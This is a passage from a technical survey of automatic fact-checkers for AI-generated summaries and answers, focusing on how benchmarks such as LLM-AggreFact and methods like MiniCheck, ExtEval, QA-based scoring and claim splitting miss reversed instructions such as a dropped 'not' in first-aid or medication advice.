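
MiniCheck changed how the training examples are made. Tang and colleagues argued that rules such as negating a sentence imitate the mistakes of older summarisers, and that a checker trained on them may not handle new kinds of error. They instead had GPT-4 write passages in which each fact in a claim follows only from two sentences together. For example, the claim that a stadium holds 3,000 people follows from one sentence giving its old capacity as 1,500 and another describing a renovation that doubled it. GPT-4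 then rewrote each passage without one of the two sentences, so that it no longer supported the claim. Tang and colleagues made a second set by deleting sentences from real news articles.

The best version of MiniCheck, trained on 14,000 of these examples and 21,000 difficult ones from an existing NLI collection, came close to GPT-4's performance at less than a four-hundredth of the cost. But deleting a sentence from a source usually leaves a claim unsupported without making it false. The new examples therefore teach the model mostly about missing evidence, and it learns about contradiction mainly from the older NLI data. This arguably makes its training data less suited to finding reversals than FactCC's.

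The scores in this table are Tang and colleagues' averages over ten collections with a fixed threshold. They didn't test FactCC.

| Checker | Compares each answer sentence with | Training | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| FactCC | The whole source | News sentences altered by rule, including negation | – |
| SummaC, zero-shot | Source sentences (paragraphs in this test) | Ordinary NLI data only | 67.9% |
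| SummaC-Conv | The same | NLI data, then 10,000 FactCC examples | 62.1% |
| AlignScore | Passages of about 350 words | 4.7 million examples from many tasks | 70.4% |
| MiniCheck (best version) | Passages of about 500 words | 35,000 examples, many with evidence removed | 74.7% |

The older checkers are still in use. In 2026, Ye and colleagues used SummaC-Conv to help train summarisers because it takes little compute, and they evaluated the results with AlignScore and FactCC.

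### Where checkers stand in 2026

Tang and colleagues assembled the ten collections in that table into the first version of LLM-AggreFact, the standard public test for these checkers. Its claims come mostly from language models and its labels from people, and nobody inserted errors on purpose. It has since gained an eleventh collection, *RAGTruth*, and its test set now contains 29,320 claims.

*GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) lists the best published results as of 15 November 2026 beside the result for its own system. The figure for Qwen3-32B, an open-weight general language model, comes from *HalluGuard* (2025).

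| Checker | Year of result | Collections | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck | 2024 | 10 | 74.7% |
| GPT-4 | 2024 | 10 | 75.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2025 | 11 | 77.6% |
| d1-ultra | 2026 | 11 | 78.5% |
| Jev 1.13.0 | 2026 | 11 | 78.7% |
| Decider v1.2 | 2026 | 11 | 78.7% |
| Clef | 2026 | 11 | 79.0% |
| nimble-v4-max | 2026 | 11 | 79.5% |
| GauntletScore | 2026 | 11 | 79.5% |

Five of the six 2026 entries are what their makers call decision models, which return probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. GauntletScore combines two decision models with a general-purpose frontier model and counts a contradiction only if two of the three agree. The general-purpose model alone, given a single instruction, did about as well, scoring 79.6% on a sample of 2,992 claims where the full system scored 80.0%.

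The table overstates progress, because the newer averages are raised by *RAGTruth*, on which the leading systems score between 87% and 91%. On the original ten collections, GauntletScore averages 78.7%, only 3.4 points above GPT-4's result in 2024. The order of the top systems also means little. Hobbs and Hinson, whose company sells GauntletScore, give a 95% confidence interval of 78.5% to 80.5%, which includes the scores of nearly all its closest rivals. The test labels are also public, so any of these models may have seen them in training.

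Averaged over the collections, GauntletScore passes 82% of supported claims and catches 77% of unsupported ones. It does worse on AggreFact-CNN, a collection of news articles with summaries of several sentences, where it caught 33 of the 57 unsupported summaries. One of its decision models caught 21 on its own. GauntletScore was right about 15 summaries that this model got wrong, eight of them because it checked one sentence at a time. AI agents did that analysis and no person checked it, but the result is consistent with the arithmetic of averaging.

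### Why "unsupported" doesn't mean "reversed"

None of these scores measures how well a checker finds reversals. LLM-AggreFact has only two labels, supported and unsupported, and "unsupported" covers both claims the source contradicts and claims it doesn't mention. Tang and colleagues left out a separate class for contradiction because "contradictions are rare in our benchmark". They also merged contradiction with neutral when they trained MiniCheck, so it doesn't output a separate score for contradiction.

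Because reversals are rare, a checker's average score is almost useless for judging how well it detects them. If 100 unsupported claims consist of five reversals and 95 invented details, one checker might catch 77 invented details and no reversals, while another catches 72 invented details and all five reversals. Both catch 77% of the unsupported claims, and if they pass the same share of supported claims, their balanced accuracy is identical. A developer could improve a checker's score while making it worse at finding reversals.

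The same merging affects checks on real answers. If a checker flags 8% of answers as unsupported, anywhere from none to all of those could be reversals. The unflagged answers may also contain reversals, because a checker that responds to shared words can pass a sentence that has lost its "not". A later section covers tests with negated text, which measure how often that happens.

Two of the collections in LLM-AggreFact originally had finer labels. REVEAL marked some statements as contradictory, and FactCheck-GPT marked some as refuted, but Tang and colleagues converted both labels to "unsupported". A researcher could use the original labels to count how many contradictions, including polarity reversals, each checker catches.

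Other researchers are building checkers that name the type of error. *InFi-Check* (2026) tests one on Pagnoni and colleagues' FRANK labels and on a new set of its own. An error type is more informative than a yes or no, though FRANK's types don't isolate reversals. For now, it is more practical to use a strong supported/unsupported checker as a first filter, then run a three-way NLI model on the sentences flagged as unsupported and have people label those with a high probability of contradiction. People also need to label a random sample of the unflagged answers, or the reversals that the filter passes will go undetected.

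### Long sources and the sentence that never gets checked

Many sources are too long for an NLI model to process at once. In pilot experiments, Laban and colleagues found that the models failed on documents of 50 sentences or more. A checker can process a long source passage by passage, as AlignScore does, or first retrieve the parts that seem relevant and use only those.

Mujahid and colleagues use a typical form of retrieval. A program converts every sentence of the source and the answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar numbers. For each answer sentence it picks the *K* most similar source sentences and adds the *w* sentences on either side of each. The checker scores the answer sentence against each of these snippets, and the program keeps the highest score:

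score(*s*) = maxₖ *M*(*s*, *d*ₖ),

where *s* is the answer sentence, *d*ₖ is the *k*-th snippet and *M* is the checker. The average over all answer sentences is the score of the answer, as in SummaC.

This works fairly well for the ibuprofen warning. The reversed sentence shares nearly all its words with the original, so the program will almost certainly retrieve the right passage, and the result then depends on whether the checker responds to the "not". Conditions and exceptions are harder. Suppose a long leaflet allows ibuprofen for headaches, and a page later says, "None of this applies to people with kidney disease." Someone with kidney disease asks about headaches and gets the answer "You can take ibuprofen." The sentence that allows ibuprofen closely matches this answer. The exception mentions neither ibuprofen nor headaches, so the program may not retrieve it among the *K* sentences,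 and the checker would then pass the answer.

Retrieving more snippets doesn't necessarily help. The formula keeps the highest score, so one supporting snippet is enough even if another contains the exception. A contradiction score may miss the exception too, since it only contradicts the answer when combined with the permission and the reader's question. The permission and the exception have to be in the same snippet for the conflict to be detected, and a window of one or two sentences won't include both if they are far apart on the page. The same problem arises with several sources. Tang and colleagues count a claim as supported if any one of its documents supports it, so a recommendation backed by one cited page passes even if another warns against it.

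Mujahid and colleagues scored summaries of court judgments against single retrieved sentences and against snippets that included two extra sentences on each side. With the longer snippets, AlignScore's average rose from 0.36 to 0.64 and MiniCheck's from 0.47 to 0.60, but the zero-shot SummaC score rose only from 0.36 to 0.39. AlignScore and MiniCheck evidently use the extra context. Whether it makes them more accurate is unknown, because the study had no human labels for these summaries, and a higher score is an improvement only if the summary is sound. For the judgments and the science fiction stories, scores also tended to fall for general claims that resemble many parts of the source. The evidence for such claims is probably scattered.

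Newer models can take in far more text at once. A version of MiniCheck from 2024 or later, for example, accepts about 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). This often makes retrieval unnecessary, but long sources are still harder to score. GauntletScore's balanced accuracy is 81% for sources under 200 words and 77% for those of 800 words or more, although the longer sources also come from a different mix of collections. Patient records and clinical guidelines are usually longer than 800 words.

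A tester who has to retrieve passages can reduce the risk by choosing them for polarity as well as similarity. This means adding to every snippet its section heading and any sentence from the same section that contains a word such as "unless", "except", "avoid" or "not". The extra sentences will cause some false alarms, but without them the checker may never receive the words that show whether the answer reverses the source, and a better NLI model can't make up for that.

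## Checking answers copied word for word

If a program copied an answer word for word, every sentence in the answer has an exact match in the source, so an entailment model that compares single sentences will find nothing wrong.

AdventHealth's *How To Help Someone Having a Seizure* has a line ending in "you shouldn't:" followed by four bare items, the same layout that caused Google's seizure error. Suppose a search engine copies only the items, and a tester scores them with the zero-shot SummaC method, which gives each answer sentence the highest entailment probability from any source sentence. The probabilities in this table are invented.

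| Copied item | Entailment from the same item on the page | Contradiction from the line above the list |
|---|---|---|
| Administer CPR or mouth-to-mouth breathing | 0.99 | 0.04 |
| Hold the person down or try to restrict their movement | 0.99 | 0.03 |
| Offer food or water until they're fully alert and responsive | 0.99 | 0.03 |
| Put anything in their mouth | 0.99 | 0.04 |

The answer scores 0.99 and passes. Any other selection of whole sentences from the page would also score about 0.99, so the score doesn't show whether the program chose well. The contradiction score, which caught the reversed ibuprofen warning, fails here too, because the line above the list forbids something without naming it and so doesn't contradict any of the items by itself.

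If the program had worked from the CDC's page, where each item has its own "Don't", and had dropped that word, the checker would probably have caught the error. The source would have contained "Don't hold the person down", which contradicts the answer. The reader gets the same bad advice in both cases, but the checker finds it only if the page repeats the prohibition in every item.

Checkers that use longer passages, such as AlignScore and MiniCheck, can process the prohibition and the item together. But a word-for-word match looks like very strong support, and FactCC was trained to treat copied sentences as faithful.

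### What people found in 1,600 copied summaries

Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2023), in *Extractive is not Faithful*, measured how often copying misleads readers of news summaries. They ran 16 extractive systems on 100 articles from a standard collection of CNN and Daily Mail stories, producing 1,600 summaries. Most systems copy whole sentences, but one pieces together parts of sentences.

Four annotators with training in language processing, two of whom co-wrote the paper, spent about three months on the labels. Two people labelled each summary independently. They then discussed and resolved their disagreements about pronouns and linking words, because those errors leave little room for opinion. For the vaguer label "misleading", each annotator looked again at the summaries that only their partner had flagged, but didn't have to agree. Of the 149 summaries that at least one annotator called misleading,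 the study counts only the 79 that both did.

| Type of problem | What goes wrong | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect coreference | A word such as "she" or "that" refers to something else than it did in the article | 63 (3.9%) |
| Incomplete coreference | Such a word refers to nothing, or could refer to several things | 247 (15.4%) |
| Incorrect discourse | A sentence with a linking word such as "but", or part of a sentence, attaches to the wrong neighbour | 18 (1.1%) |
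| Incomplete discourse | The text it should attach to is missing | 171 (10.7%) |
| Other misleading information | The choice of sentences gives a wrong impression | 79 (4.9%) |
| At least one of these | | 484 (30.3%) |

Most of these problems are not reversals. The two "incomplete" types account for 418 of the 578 labels, and they often confuse readers rather than misinform them. One summary of an article about Mount Everest opens with "But they do leave their trash" and never explains who "they" are. The "incorrect" types change the meaning, though not necessarily the polarity. Another Everest summary joined the deaths of more than 200 climbers to the words "to clean up the trash", as if they had died collecting rubbish rather than trying to climb the mountain. The paper's closest example to a reversal is a summary that could make readers think a group of football players and wrestlers had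 won a contest and eaten 13 pounds of steak.

Zhang and colleagues didn't count reversals separately, so their 30.3% can't be turned into a reversal rate. News articles are also mostly continuous prose and probably seldom contain a list under "do not". A program has many more chances to lose a prohibition on pages of health advice.

The simplest system, which copies the first three sentences of the article, had 0.05 problems per summary. The worst had 1.04. It was an "oracle" that is given the human-written summary and picks the parts of sentences that share the most words with it. Although its summaries were the most misleading, it had by far the highest ROUGE-2 score for word overlap (33, against 13 for the first three sentences). One reason for its problems is that oracles often take sentences from the middle of an article, without the text that introduced them. A search engine does much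 the same when it looks for the passage that best fits a query.

### How the automatic scores did

Zhang and colleagues compared five existing automatic scores with the human labels. They counted the types of problem in each summary, from zero to five, and calculated the correlation between this count and each score, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no relation.

| Score | What it compares | Correlation with the human total |
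|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-2 | Pairs of adjacent words | −0.04 |
| DAE | Grammatical links between words | 0.05 |
| FactCC | Each summary sentence with the article | 0.11 |
| QuestEval | Answers to questions about both texts | 0.17 |
| BERTScore (precision) | Embeddings of the words in context | 0.37 |

FactCC shows the problem most clearly. Its scores range from 0 to 1, and 15 of the 16 systems averaged 0.90 or more. HeterGraph averaged 1.00, although people found about one problem for every four of its summaries. BERTScore may do better because a word's embedding depends on the surrounding text, so the embeddings of a copied sentence change when its neighbours do.

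The researchers then built their own score, ExtEval, which has a part for each way that copying goes wrong.

- *Incorrect coreference.* A program groups all the words that refer to the same person or thing, once in the article and once in the summary. This part gives 1 if a word belongs to different groups in the two texts.
- *Incomplete coreference.* This gives 1 if the summary introduces someone with a pronoun or a phrase like "the man" when the article had mentioned them earlier.
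- *Discourse.* This gives 1 if a sentence contains a linking word from a fixed list, such as "but" or "however", and the neighbouring sentence it needs is missing. It also gives 1 if part of a sentence appears without the part before it.
- *Sentiment.* A classifier rates how positive each sentence is. This part is the difference between the summary's average and the article's, from 0 to 1.

ExtEval is the sum of the four parts. Its correlation with the human total was 0.54, the highest of any score in the study. The parts for incomplete coreference (0.48) and incomplete discourse (0.61) did well on their own types of problem, which were also the most common.

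The part for incorrect coreference is precise but missed more than half of the cases. It flagged 32 summaries and was right about 28, a precision of 87.5%. Those 28 were 46.7% of the 60 cases that the paper uses for this calculation (the share would be 44% with the 63 cases in its main results). A simple program that replaced the faulty word with the first mention in the article repaired 16 of the 28.

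The sentiment part is the only one aimed at misleading summaries, and its correlation with that label was just 0.14. Sentiment is a poor stand-in for polarity, so a sentiment classifier can miss a change from harm to benefit. "Hold the person down" and "do not hold the person down" give opposite instructions, but both are unpleasant, as are many other sentences on a page about emergencies.

The 0.54 is probably optimistic too. The researchers drew ExtEval's lists of pronouns and linking words from frequent terms in the same summaries they tested it on. When they tried it on summaries by four extractive systems from another collection, SummEval, the correlation for individual summaries was only 0.10. But the SummEval labels were general consistency ratings, which may not have penalised dangling pronouns.

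ExtEval would probably not help with the AdventHealth list. The list contains only one of the linking words it checks for, the "and" in "fully alert and responsive", which is unrelated to the missing prohibition. ExtEval might flag "the person", because the page has mentioned that person before, but it would equally flag "turn the person on their side", which is good advice. The rule about missing parts of sentences is more likely to help. If the program treats "you shouldn't:" and the items as one sentence, it flags each item because the start of the sentence, including "you shouldn't", is missing, but the rule never applies if the program splits the page at line breaks.

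### Keeping the heading with the list

Having a language model write every answer, instead of copying from the source, would make answers harder to check. Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024), in *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, had people evaluate seven systems that ranged from plain snippets to freely written answers. As the answers moved away from the sources' wording, the proportion of properly cited sentences fell by as much as half, and people took up to three times as long to check a citation. Someone checking an exact quotation only has to make sure that it isn't out of context, so it makes sense to keep copying and restore any context the quotation has lost.

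The easiest fix is to keep each passage together with the headings above it. Many chatbots and search tools already use retrieval-augmented generation, which splits pages into short chunks, searches the chunks, and gives the best ones to a language model. Several recent methods preserve more of the page when they split it. *Vision-Guided Chunking Is All You Need* (2025) gives every chunk three levels of heading (document, section and topic). A chunk with no heading of its own inherits one from the level above. *Web Retrieval-Aware Chunking (W-RAC) for Efficient and Cost-Effective Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2026) repeats a parent heading in every chunk that belongs to it and forbids splitting a list of instructions. *Three Sides of Retrieval* (2026) also matches the query against section headings and loads the full pages of the matching sections, up to five pages by default.

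On the AdventHealth page, all three would probably preserve the meaning, because the section's heading begins "What Not To Do". They'd be less reliable on a page with a neutral heading, such as "Seizure first aid", where the words "you shouldn't:" appear only in an ordinary line of text. A program that repeats headings would attach the wrong words there, so it needs an extra rule that the line introducing a list belongs to every item in it.

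The program also has to show the reader what it kept. Even if a chunk contains the prohibition, the snippet box can display the four items without it, because the box has room for only a few lines. A language model can also receive the whole section and leave the "not" out of its answer.

The same repair works on the checker's side. If the tester joins the heading to the source item to make "You shouldn't hold the person down or try to restrict their movement", the copied item no longer has an exact match in the source. Its entailment probability might fall from 0.99 to 0.01 and its contradiction probability rise to 0.97. The joined line has to replace the bare item in the source, because otherwise the method will pick the exact match again. If the answer also displays the heading, the tester must join it to the answer's items too, or the checker will fail a good answer.

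A program can avoid creating double negatives in lists like the CDC's by leaving an item unchanged if it already contains a negative word, but this fails for items such as "leave them without a pillow".

Publishers can protect their readers without waiting for search engines. They can start every list item with "Don't", as the CDC does, or mark the list with an attribute that keeps it out of snippets, according to Google's *Featured snippets and your website*.

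### Rewriting the passage so that it stands alone

A program can also add the missing context to the sentence itself. *Decontextualization* (Choi, Palomaki and colleagues, 2021) defines this task. A rewritten sentence is valid if a reader can understand it without any context and it is true in exactly the same circumstances as the original sentence in its context. In the paper's example, "Their best result thus far was reaching the 2018 final" becomes a sentence that names the Croatian football team and the World Cup.

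The definition covers what a sentence states but not what it implies. If someone asks whether Croatia has ever won the World Cup, the sentence about the 2018 final implies that it hasn't, but a valid rewrite doesn't have to preserve that "no". This matters for polarity because readers take snippets as answers to their questions.

Choi and colleagues had 28 people rewrite sentences from Wikipedia so that they could stand alone. Around 60% of the sentences needed only a small edit, about 30% needed none, and roughly 10% depended too heavily on the surrounding text. The usual edits replaced a pronoun or completed a name. In 7% of a sample of 200, people added a phrase that applies to the whole sentence, such as "in Greek mythology". Adding "you should not" to the seizure list would be an edit of this kind.

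The researchers trained a model on 11,290 of these examples. Its input included the page title and section headings, because a pilot had shown that the headings were often necessary. On 100 sentences that both people and the model had edited, two of the researchers judged 67.5% of the model's rewrites sufficient and correct, compared with 78.5% of the human ones. The model seldom invented facts. Its main weakness was leaving out needed edits, which is the dangerous mistake when the source is a list of prohibitions.

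Suppose the model turns "Hold the person down" into "Hold a person who is having a seizure down." The new sentence makes clear who "the person" is and can be understood by itself, but it still says the opposite of the source and is now more convincing. A good rewrite would be "You should not hold down a person who is having a seizure." Only the second half of the definition, about keeping the meaning, rules out the first rewrite.

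A prompt in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) runs into this difficulty. It defines a stand-alone claim in the same two parts, but then tells the language model to consider what questions a reader of the claim alone would have, and to leave the claim unchanged if there would be none. A reader of "Put anything in their mouth" might ask whose mouth. They are less likely to ask whether the page forbids it, because nothing in the words suggests that something is missing. (The odd "anything" is a clue, since English normally uses it after a negative, but a hurried reader could miss it.)

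Newer methods change how the program finds the missing context. According to the overview in *DnDScore* (2024), one group generates questions about snippets from scientific papers, answers them and then rewrites the snippets, while Gunjal and Durrett study how to add as little as possible. *Improving Zero-shot Sentence Decontextualisation with Content Selection and Planning* (2025) argues that earlier methods still miss pronouns and background, and its method selects the relevant content before rewriting. For prohibitions, that content should always include the heading and the line that introduces the list. *From Articles to Premises* (2026), which collects evidence from fact-checking articles, keeps both the published sentence and a language model's rewrite. This is sensible because a rewrite is no longer a quotation and needs checking like any other written answer.

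Readers seem to like the rewritten sentences. In Choi and colleagues' user study, people compared two forms of the answer to each of 150 questions. They preferred the rewritten sentence 730 times and the original 426 times, with no preference in the other 364. But the questions asked for simple facts, and people wrote the rewrites. The researchers also chose Wikipedia because other kinds of text had proved harder, and even within Wikipedia the crowd workers struggled more with medical articles. The 67.5% may therefore be too high for health advice.

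### Asking what a reader would conclude

The remaining repair leaves the snippet unchanged and checks what a reader would understand from it. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) does this for news previews, which consist of a headline and a picture that link to an article. A model describes what a reader would understand from the preview alone, then from the full article. It compares the two descriptions, decides whether the difference substantially changes the nature or implications of the event, and explains what the preview left out.

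This is close to the procedure people can use to label reversals, and it suits copied answers because it doesn't depend on matching sentences. For the seizure list, the two descriptions might be "I should hold the person down and put something in their mouth" and "I should do neither". An ordinary NLI model could classify those as contradictory. A tester can also include the reader's question, so the check could catch the advice about pulling a tick "upward", which misleads only someone who has asked about using their teeth.

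The threshold needs changing because a preview can leave out something important without reversing the meaning. To count only reversals, a tester should ask whether the two readers would do or believe opposite things.

A language model used as the reader was probably trained on a good deal of first-aid advice, so it may treat the four items as things not to do and supply the missing "not" itself. The two descriptions would then agree and the snippet would pass. To reduce this risk, the tester can run the first step separately, without the source, and tell the model to take the snippet literally. It also helps to test the checker on invented rules that can't have been in the model's training data, such as a list of buttons not to press on an imaginary machine.

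The comparison has to include the full source. *RCMN* (2026) tested models on misleading public messages, giving them the claim and some context but not the fuller evidence behind the reference labels. The models could often work out how a reader would interpret a message, but they were much less reliable at identifying how it misled, especially when that depended on something omitted or taken out of context. A snippet copied without its heading has the same fault, which the text of the source page would reveal.

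Those words must also survive when the page is converted to text. If the program that prepares the source for the checker strips out headings, or puts "you shouldn't:" in a different chunk from the list, both descriptions will show holding the person down as recommended. A tester can find this problem with little effort by reading a few dozen converted pages next to the originals before running any checker.

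## Checking with questions, separate claims and language model judges

A tester can also answer the same question from the source and from the extracted answer, then compare the results. For "Should I put something in the person's mouth?", the copied seizure list gives a yes and the full page gives a no, although every copied item matches the page exactly. But researchers developed this method mainly to catch wrong names and invented details in news summaries. Most of their questions are who, what or when questions, which often miss a reversal.

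### Asking who and what

Durmus, He and Diab (2020), in *FEQA*, use four steps.

1. A program picks a name or noun phrase from a sentence of the summary.
2. A language model writes a question that the phrase answers.
3. A second model answers the question from the source.
4. A score measures how many words the two answers share.

*QAFactEval* (Fabbri, Wu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a summary that reads "The Knicks beat the Bucks", when in the article they beat the Rockets. The question is "Who did the Knicks beat?" The answer from the article, "the Rockets", doesn't match "the Bucks", so the summary gets a low score.

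Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020), in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, answer every question from both texts. Their method is called QAGS. If question *k* gets the answer *a*ₖ from the summary and *b*ₖ from the source, the score over *K* questions is

score = (1/*K*) Σₖ sim(*a*ₖ, *b*ₖ),

where sim is the word overlap between two answers. They normally used 20 questions, and the score's correlation with human ratings of CNN and Daily Mail summaries was 0.55, compared with 0.18 for ROUGE-2. With ten questions it was 0.41.

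The answering model in *QuestEval* (2021) can also reply that a question is unanswerable. In QAFactEval, Fabbri and colleagues give the summary no credit for a question the source can't answer. When they dropped this rule, balanced accuracy fell from 77.5% to 72.1% on their validation data. It fell to 66.4% when they asked only about names, because the average summary contained only three names. On the test data, QAFactEval reached 77.8%, two points above the best entailment checker in the comparison.

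These scores cover errors of all kinds. Suppose the leaflet reads "You should not take ibuprofen with these tablets" and the output reads "You should take ibuprofen with them", with the missing "not" as its only error.

| Question | Reply from the answer | Reply from the leaflet |
|---|---|---|
| What should you take with the tablets? | Ibuprofen | "Ibuprofen" or "unanswerable" |
| Should you take ibuprofen with the tablets? | Yes | No |

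The program writes its questions from the faulty answer, so the "what" question also lacks the "not". A model that matches words will find "ibuprofen" in the leaflet, and the reversed answer will get a full score. A more careful model will find the question unanswerable and the score will be zero, but the score would also be zero if the leaflet had never mentioned ibuprofen. Only the yes/no question shows that the two texts give opposite advice.

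Wang and colleagues argue against word overlap using the sentence "I am writing my paper in Vancouver" and its negation. QAGS could fail even on this pair, because the answer to "Where am I writing my paper?" may be "Vancouver" for both sentences.

Kamoi, Goyal and Durrett (2022), in *Shortcomings of Question Answering Based Factuality Frameworks for Error Localization*, found that about 26% of the wrong words in summaries lay outside names and noun phrases, the only places these checkers look for answers. They also found that questions often inherit errors from the summary, even when people write them. But in *GO FIGURE* (2020), question-based scores did better than most others on inserted errors that didn't involve names. A wrong verb may make a question unanswerable, but if the summary drops a "not", nearly every word of the question still matches the source.

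### Asking yes or no

Gilhuly and Shahzad (2025), in *Consistency Evaluation of News Article Summaries*, had GPT-3.5-Turbo write yes/no questions about summaries of BBC articles, then answer each one "yes", "no" or "unknown" from the summary and again from the article. Comparing the two answers distinguishes contradictions from invented details.

| Reply from the source | Reply from the summary | Result |
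|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Contradiction |
| No | Yes | Contradiction |
| Unknown | Yes or no | Unsupported detail |
| Yes or no | Unknown | Missing from the summary |
| Same reply | Same reply | Consistent |

Some of these contradictions will be wrong numbers rather than reversals of polarity, as with "Does the ticket cost £5?", but if a tester asks only whether something is safe, allowed, recommended or present, most will be reversals.

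The method is noisy. One of the summarisers, TextRank, copies two sentences from the article, yet answers based on its summaries agreed with answers based on the article on only 80% of the questions. About 10% of the questions counted as unsupported details, which leaves about 10% for contradictions and missing information. Few of these can be real reversals, since the sentences are copied. To test the checker, Gilhuly and Shahzad had the model write questions with an answer key, then answer the questions from the same summary. Its answers matched the key only 83% to 87% of the time.

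Their early prompts also produced almost only questions with the answer yes. This makes reversals hard to find, because a model that says yes too readily would pass everything. A tester can reduce the risk by asking each question in two opposite forms, such as "Should I take ibuprofen with these tablets?" and "Should I avoid ibuprofen with these tablets?", and discarding the result if the replies don't change. It also makes sense to include the reader's own question, since they will take the answer as settling it.

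A model may also answer using first-aid information from its training instead of the text, but asking it to quote the words that support each answer makes this easier to spot.

### Splitting the answer into claims

A question-based checker finds a reversed instruction only if one of its questions is about that instruction. Splitting the answer into claims covers more of the answer, because listing what a text contains is easier than writing questions about all of it.

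Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, introduced the version that many later checkers extend. They had language models write biographies, split each one into "atomic facts" (short statements with one piece of information each), and checked these against Wikipedia. The score is

FActScore = number of supported facts / total number of facts.

ChatGPT scored 58% by human labels. Its biographies averaged about 35 facts, and 40% of its sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts, so one label per sentence would have been too crude.

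FActScore can't count reversals, because its label "not supported" covers both facts that conflict with Wikipedia and facts that are missing from it. It also weights all facts equally, so one reversed instruction among 35 facts lowers the score by less than three points. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, keeps the equal weights.

Min and colleagues examined 30 unsupported facts from the search engine Perplexity. Thirteen of them each contradicted a single Wikipedia sentence. Their examples include a wrong date and a wrong award, but also a reversal, in which Perplexity listed a film among an actress's successes although Wikipedia called it a commercial failure.

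### Where a "not" or an "unless" can vanish

Suppose a leaflet for hay fever tablets reads: "You can take paracetamol with these tablets unless you have liver disease. Do not take ibuprofen or aspirin with them unless your doctor agrees."

A chatbot answers: "You can take paracetamol with them, even if you have liver disease. You should not take ibuprofen or aspirin with them unless your doctor agrees." The first sentence reverses the advice for people with liver disease, and the second is sound. A claim-based checker works through the answer in four steps.

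1. *Split the answer.* It contains one claim about each painkiller. An "unless" or "even if" can vanish here if the program treats it as a side remark, and a "not" can vanish when the program divides a list at "or".
2. *Make each claim stand alone.* "Them" becomes "the hay fever tablets". The claim about aspirin also needs its own "should not" and its own "unless", though each occurs only once in the sentence.
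3. *Find the evidence.* The program retrieves the matching sentence from the leaflet, along with its heading and any exceptions.
4. *Label the claim* as supported, contradicted or not mentioned.

| Claim after careful splitting | Label | Claim after careless splitting | Likely label |
|---|---|---|---|
| You can take paracetamol with the tablets even if you have liver disease. | Contradicted | You can take paracetamol with the tablets. | Supported |
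| You should not take ibuprofen with the tablets unless your doctor agrees. | Supported | You should not take ibuprofen with the tablets. | Supported |
| You should not take aspirin with the tablets unless your doctor agrees. | Supported | You should take aspirin with the tablets unless your doctor agrees. | Contradicted |

Both versions have two supported claims out of three, so both have a FActScore of 67%. But the careless version hides the dangerous advice about paracetamol and shows a reversal about aspirin that isn't in the answer.

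Some recent methods try to prevent this. The prompt in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) has the model list the negations, conditions and contrasts in a sentence before splitting it, then preserve all negations in the claims. *CREDENCE* (2026) repairs claims that can't stand alone, for example by changing "He" to "Albert Einstein", and checks that the claims keep the names and dates of the original sentence. That check wouldn't catch the aspirin error, because the damaged claim still has all its nouns.

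*TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) stores a claim as a subject, relation and object, with separate qualifiers for details such as time, place and condition. The claim about paracetamol would become "you / can take / paracetamol" with the qualifier "even with liver disease". The checker can then mark only the qualifier as wrong, so a tester can see where the error is. However, the score counts the main statement and each qualifier as separate units, so this dangerous advice would still receive half the score. Scores for reversals should treat the statement and its conditions as one unit.

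A simple safeguard is to check every claim against the answer it came from. When Gilhuly and Shahzad did this, GPT-3.5-Turbo judged only 87% to 93% of the claims from model-written summaries to be true of those summaries. Some of the failures may be the judge's mistakes rather than the splitter's. This test would catch the aspirin error, but it would pass "You can take paracetamol with the tablets", which does follow from the answer. To catch a lost condition, the tester can search the answer for words like "not", "unless", "except" and "even if" and check that each one appears in the right claims. The splitter can also miss a claim altogether, as Xu and colleagues' splitter did with about one fact in six.

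### Reducing claims to pairs of words

*FactSim* (Anghinoni and Sanchez, 2026) checks summaries of product reviews using word pairs instead of free-text claims. GPT-4 turns each statement into a subject and a one-word description, such as "car / fast". It rewrites negative phrases instead of keeping a negation marker, so "not fast at all" becomes "slow". "The car is fast" and "The car is not slow" therefore produce the same pair.

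The program converts each pair into an embedding and measures its similarity, from 0 to 1, to the embeddings of pairs from the reviews. A summary's consistency score is the average, over its pairs, of the similarity to the closest pair in any review. The program also calculates how well the summary covers the reviews, and FactSim is the harmonic mean of the two scores. These are some of the results for single sentences compared with "The car is fast".

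| Sentence | Meaning | FactSim | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car is not slow | Kept | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| The car is quick | Kept | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| The car is not fast | Reversed | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| The car is sluggish | Reversed | 0.53 | 0.75 |

FactSim ranks all four correctly, while ROUGE-1 gives the highest score to a reversal. But FactSim's scores for "quick" and "not fast" differ by only 0.08, which leaves little room to set a threshold. Opposites often have similar embeddings because people use them in similar contexts. An NLI model might separate the pairs better.

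The consistency score uses the closest match in any review, so a summary that calls a car slow gets the maximum score if one reviewer found it slow and seven found it fast. The coverage score would fall, but not by much if "slow" and "fast" count as 76% similar. A single word also can't express a condition, so the method works better for words such as "comfortable" and "durable" than for instructions such as "do not take with ibuprofen unless your doctor agrees".

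### Designing a language model judge

A general-purpose language model can do the whole check if the tester gives it the source and the answer and asks for a verdict. Google's FACTS Grounding benchmark uses such judges to compare chatbots. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version, which has 1,719 tasks, each with a document from a field such as medicine, law or finance. An answer counts as accurate only if the document supports everything in it that needs support. Judges also disqualify evasive answers, because a chatbot could otherwise score well by saying almost nothing.

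*Separate labels and quotations.* Jacovi and colleagues tried seven prompts on 402 answers that people had labelled. With one prompt, the judge gives a single verdict on the whole answer. With another, it labels each sentence as supported, unsupported, contradictory or not needing support, and quotes the passage that supports or contradicts it. With the single-verdict prompt, GPT-4o passed 94% of the answers that contained something the document didn't support. With the sentence labels and quotations, it passed 32% of them, but it also failed 17% of the sound answers, up from 1%. Gemini 1.5 Pro improved less, still passing 56% of the unsupported answers, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best overall with a different prompt, so a tester should try several prompts on each judge.

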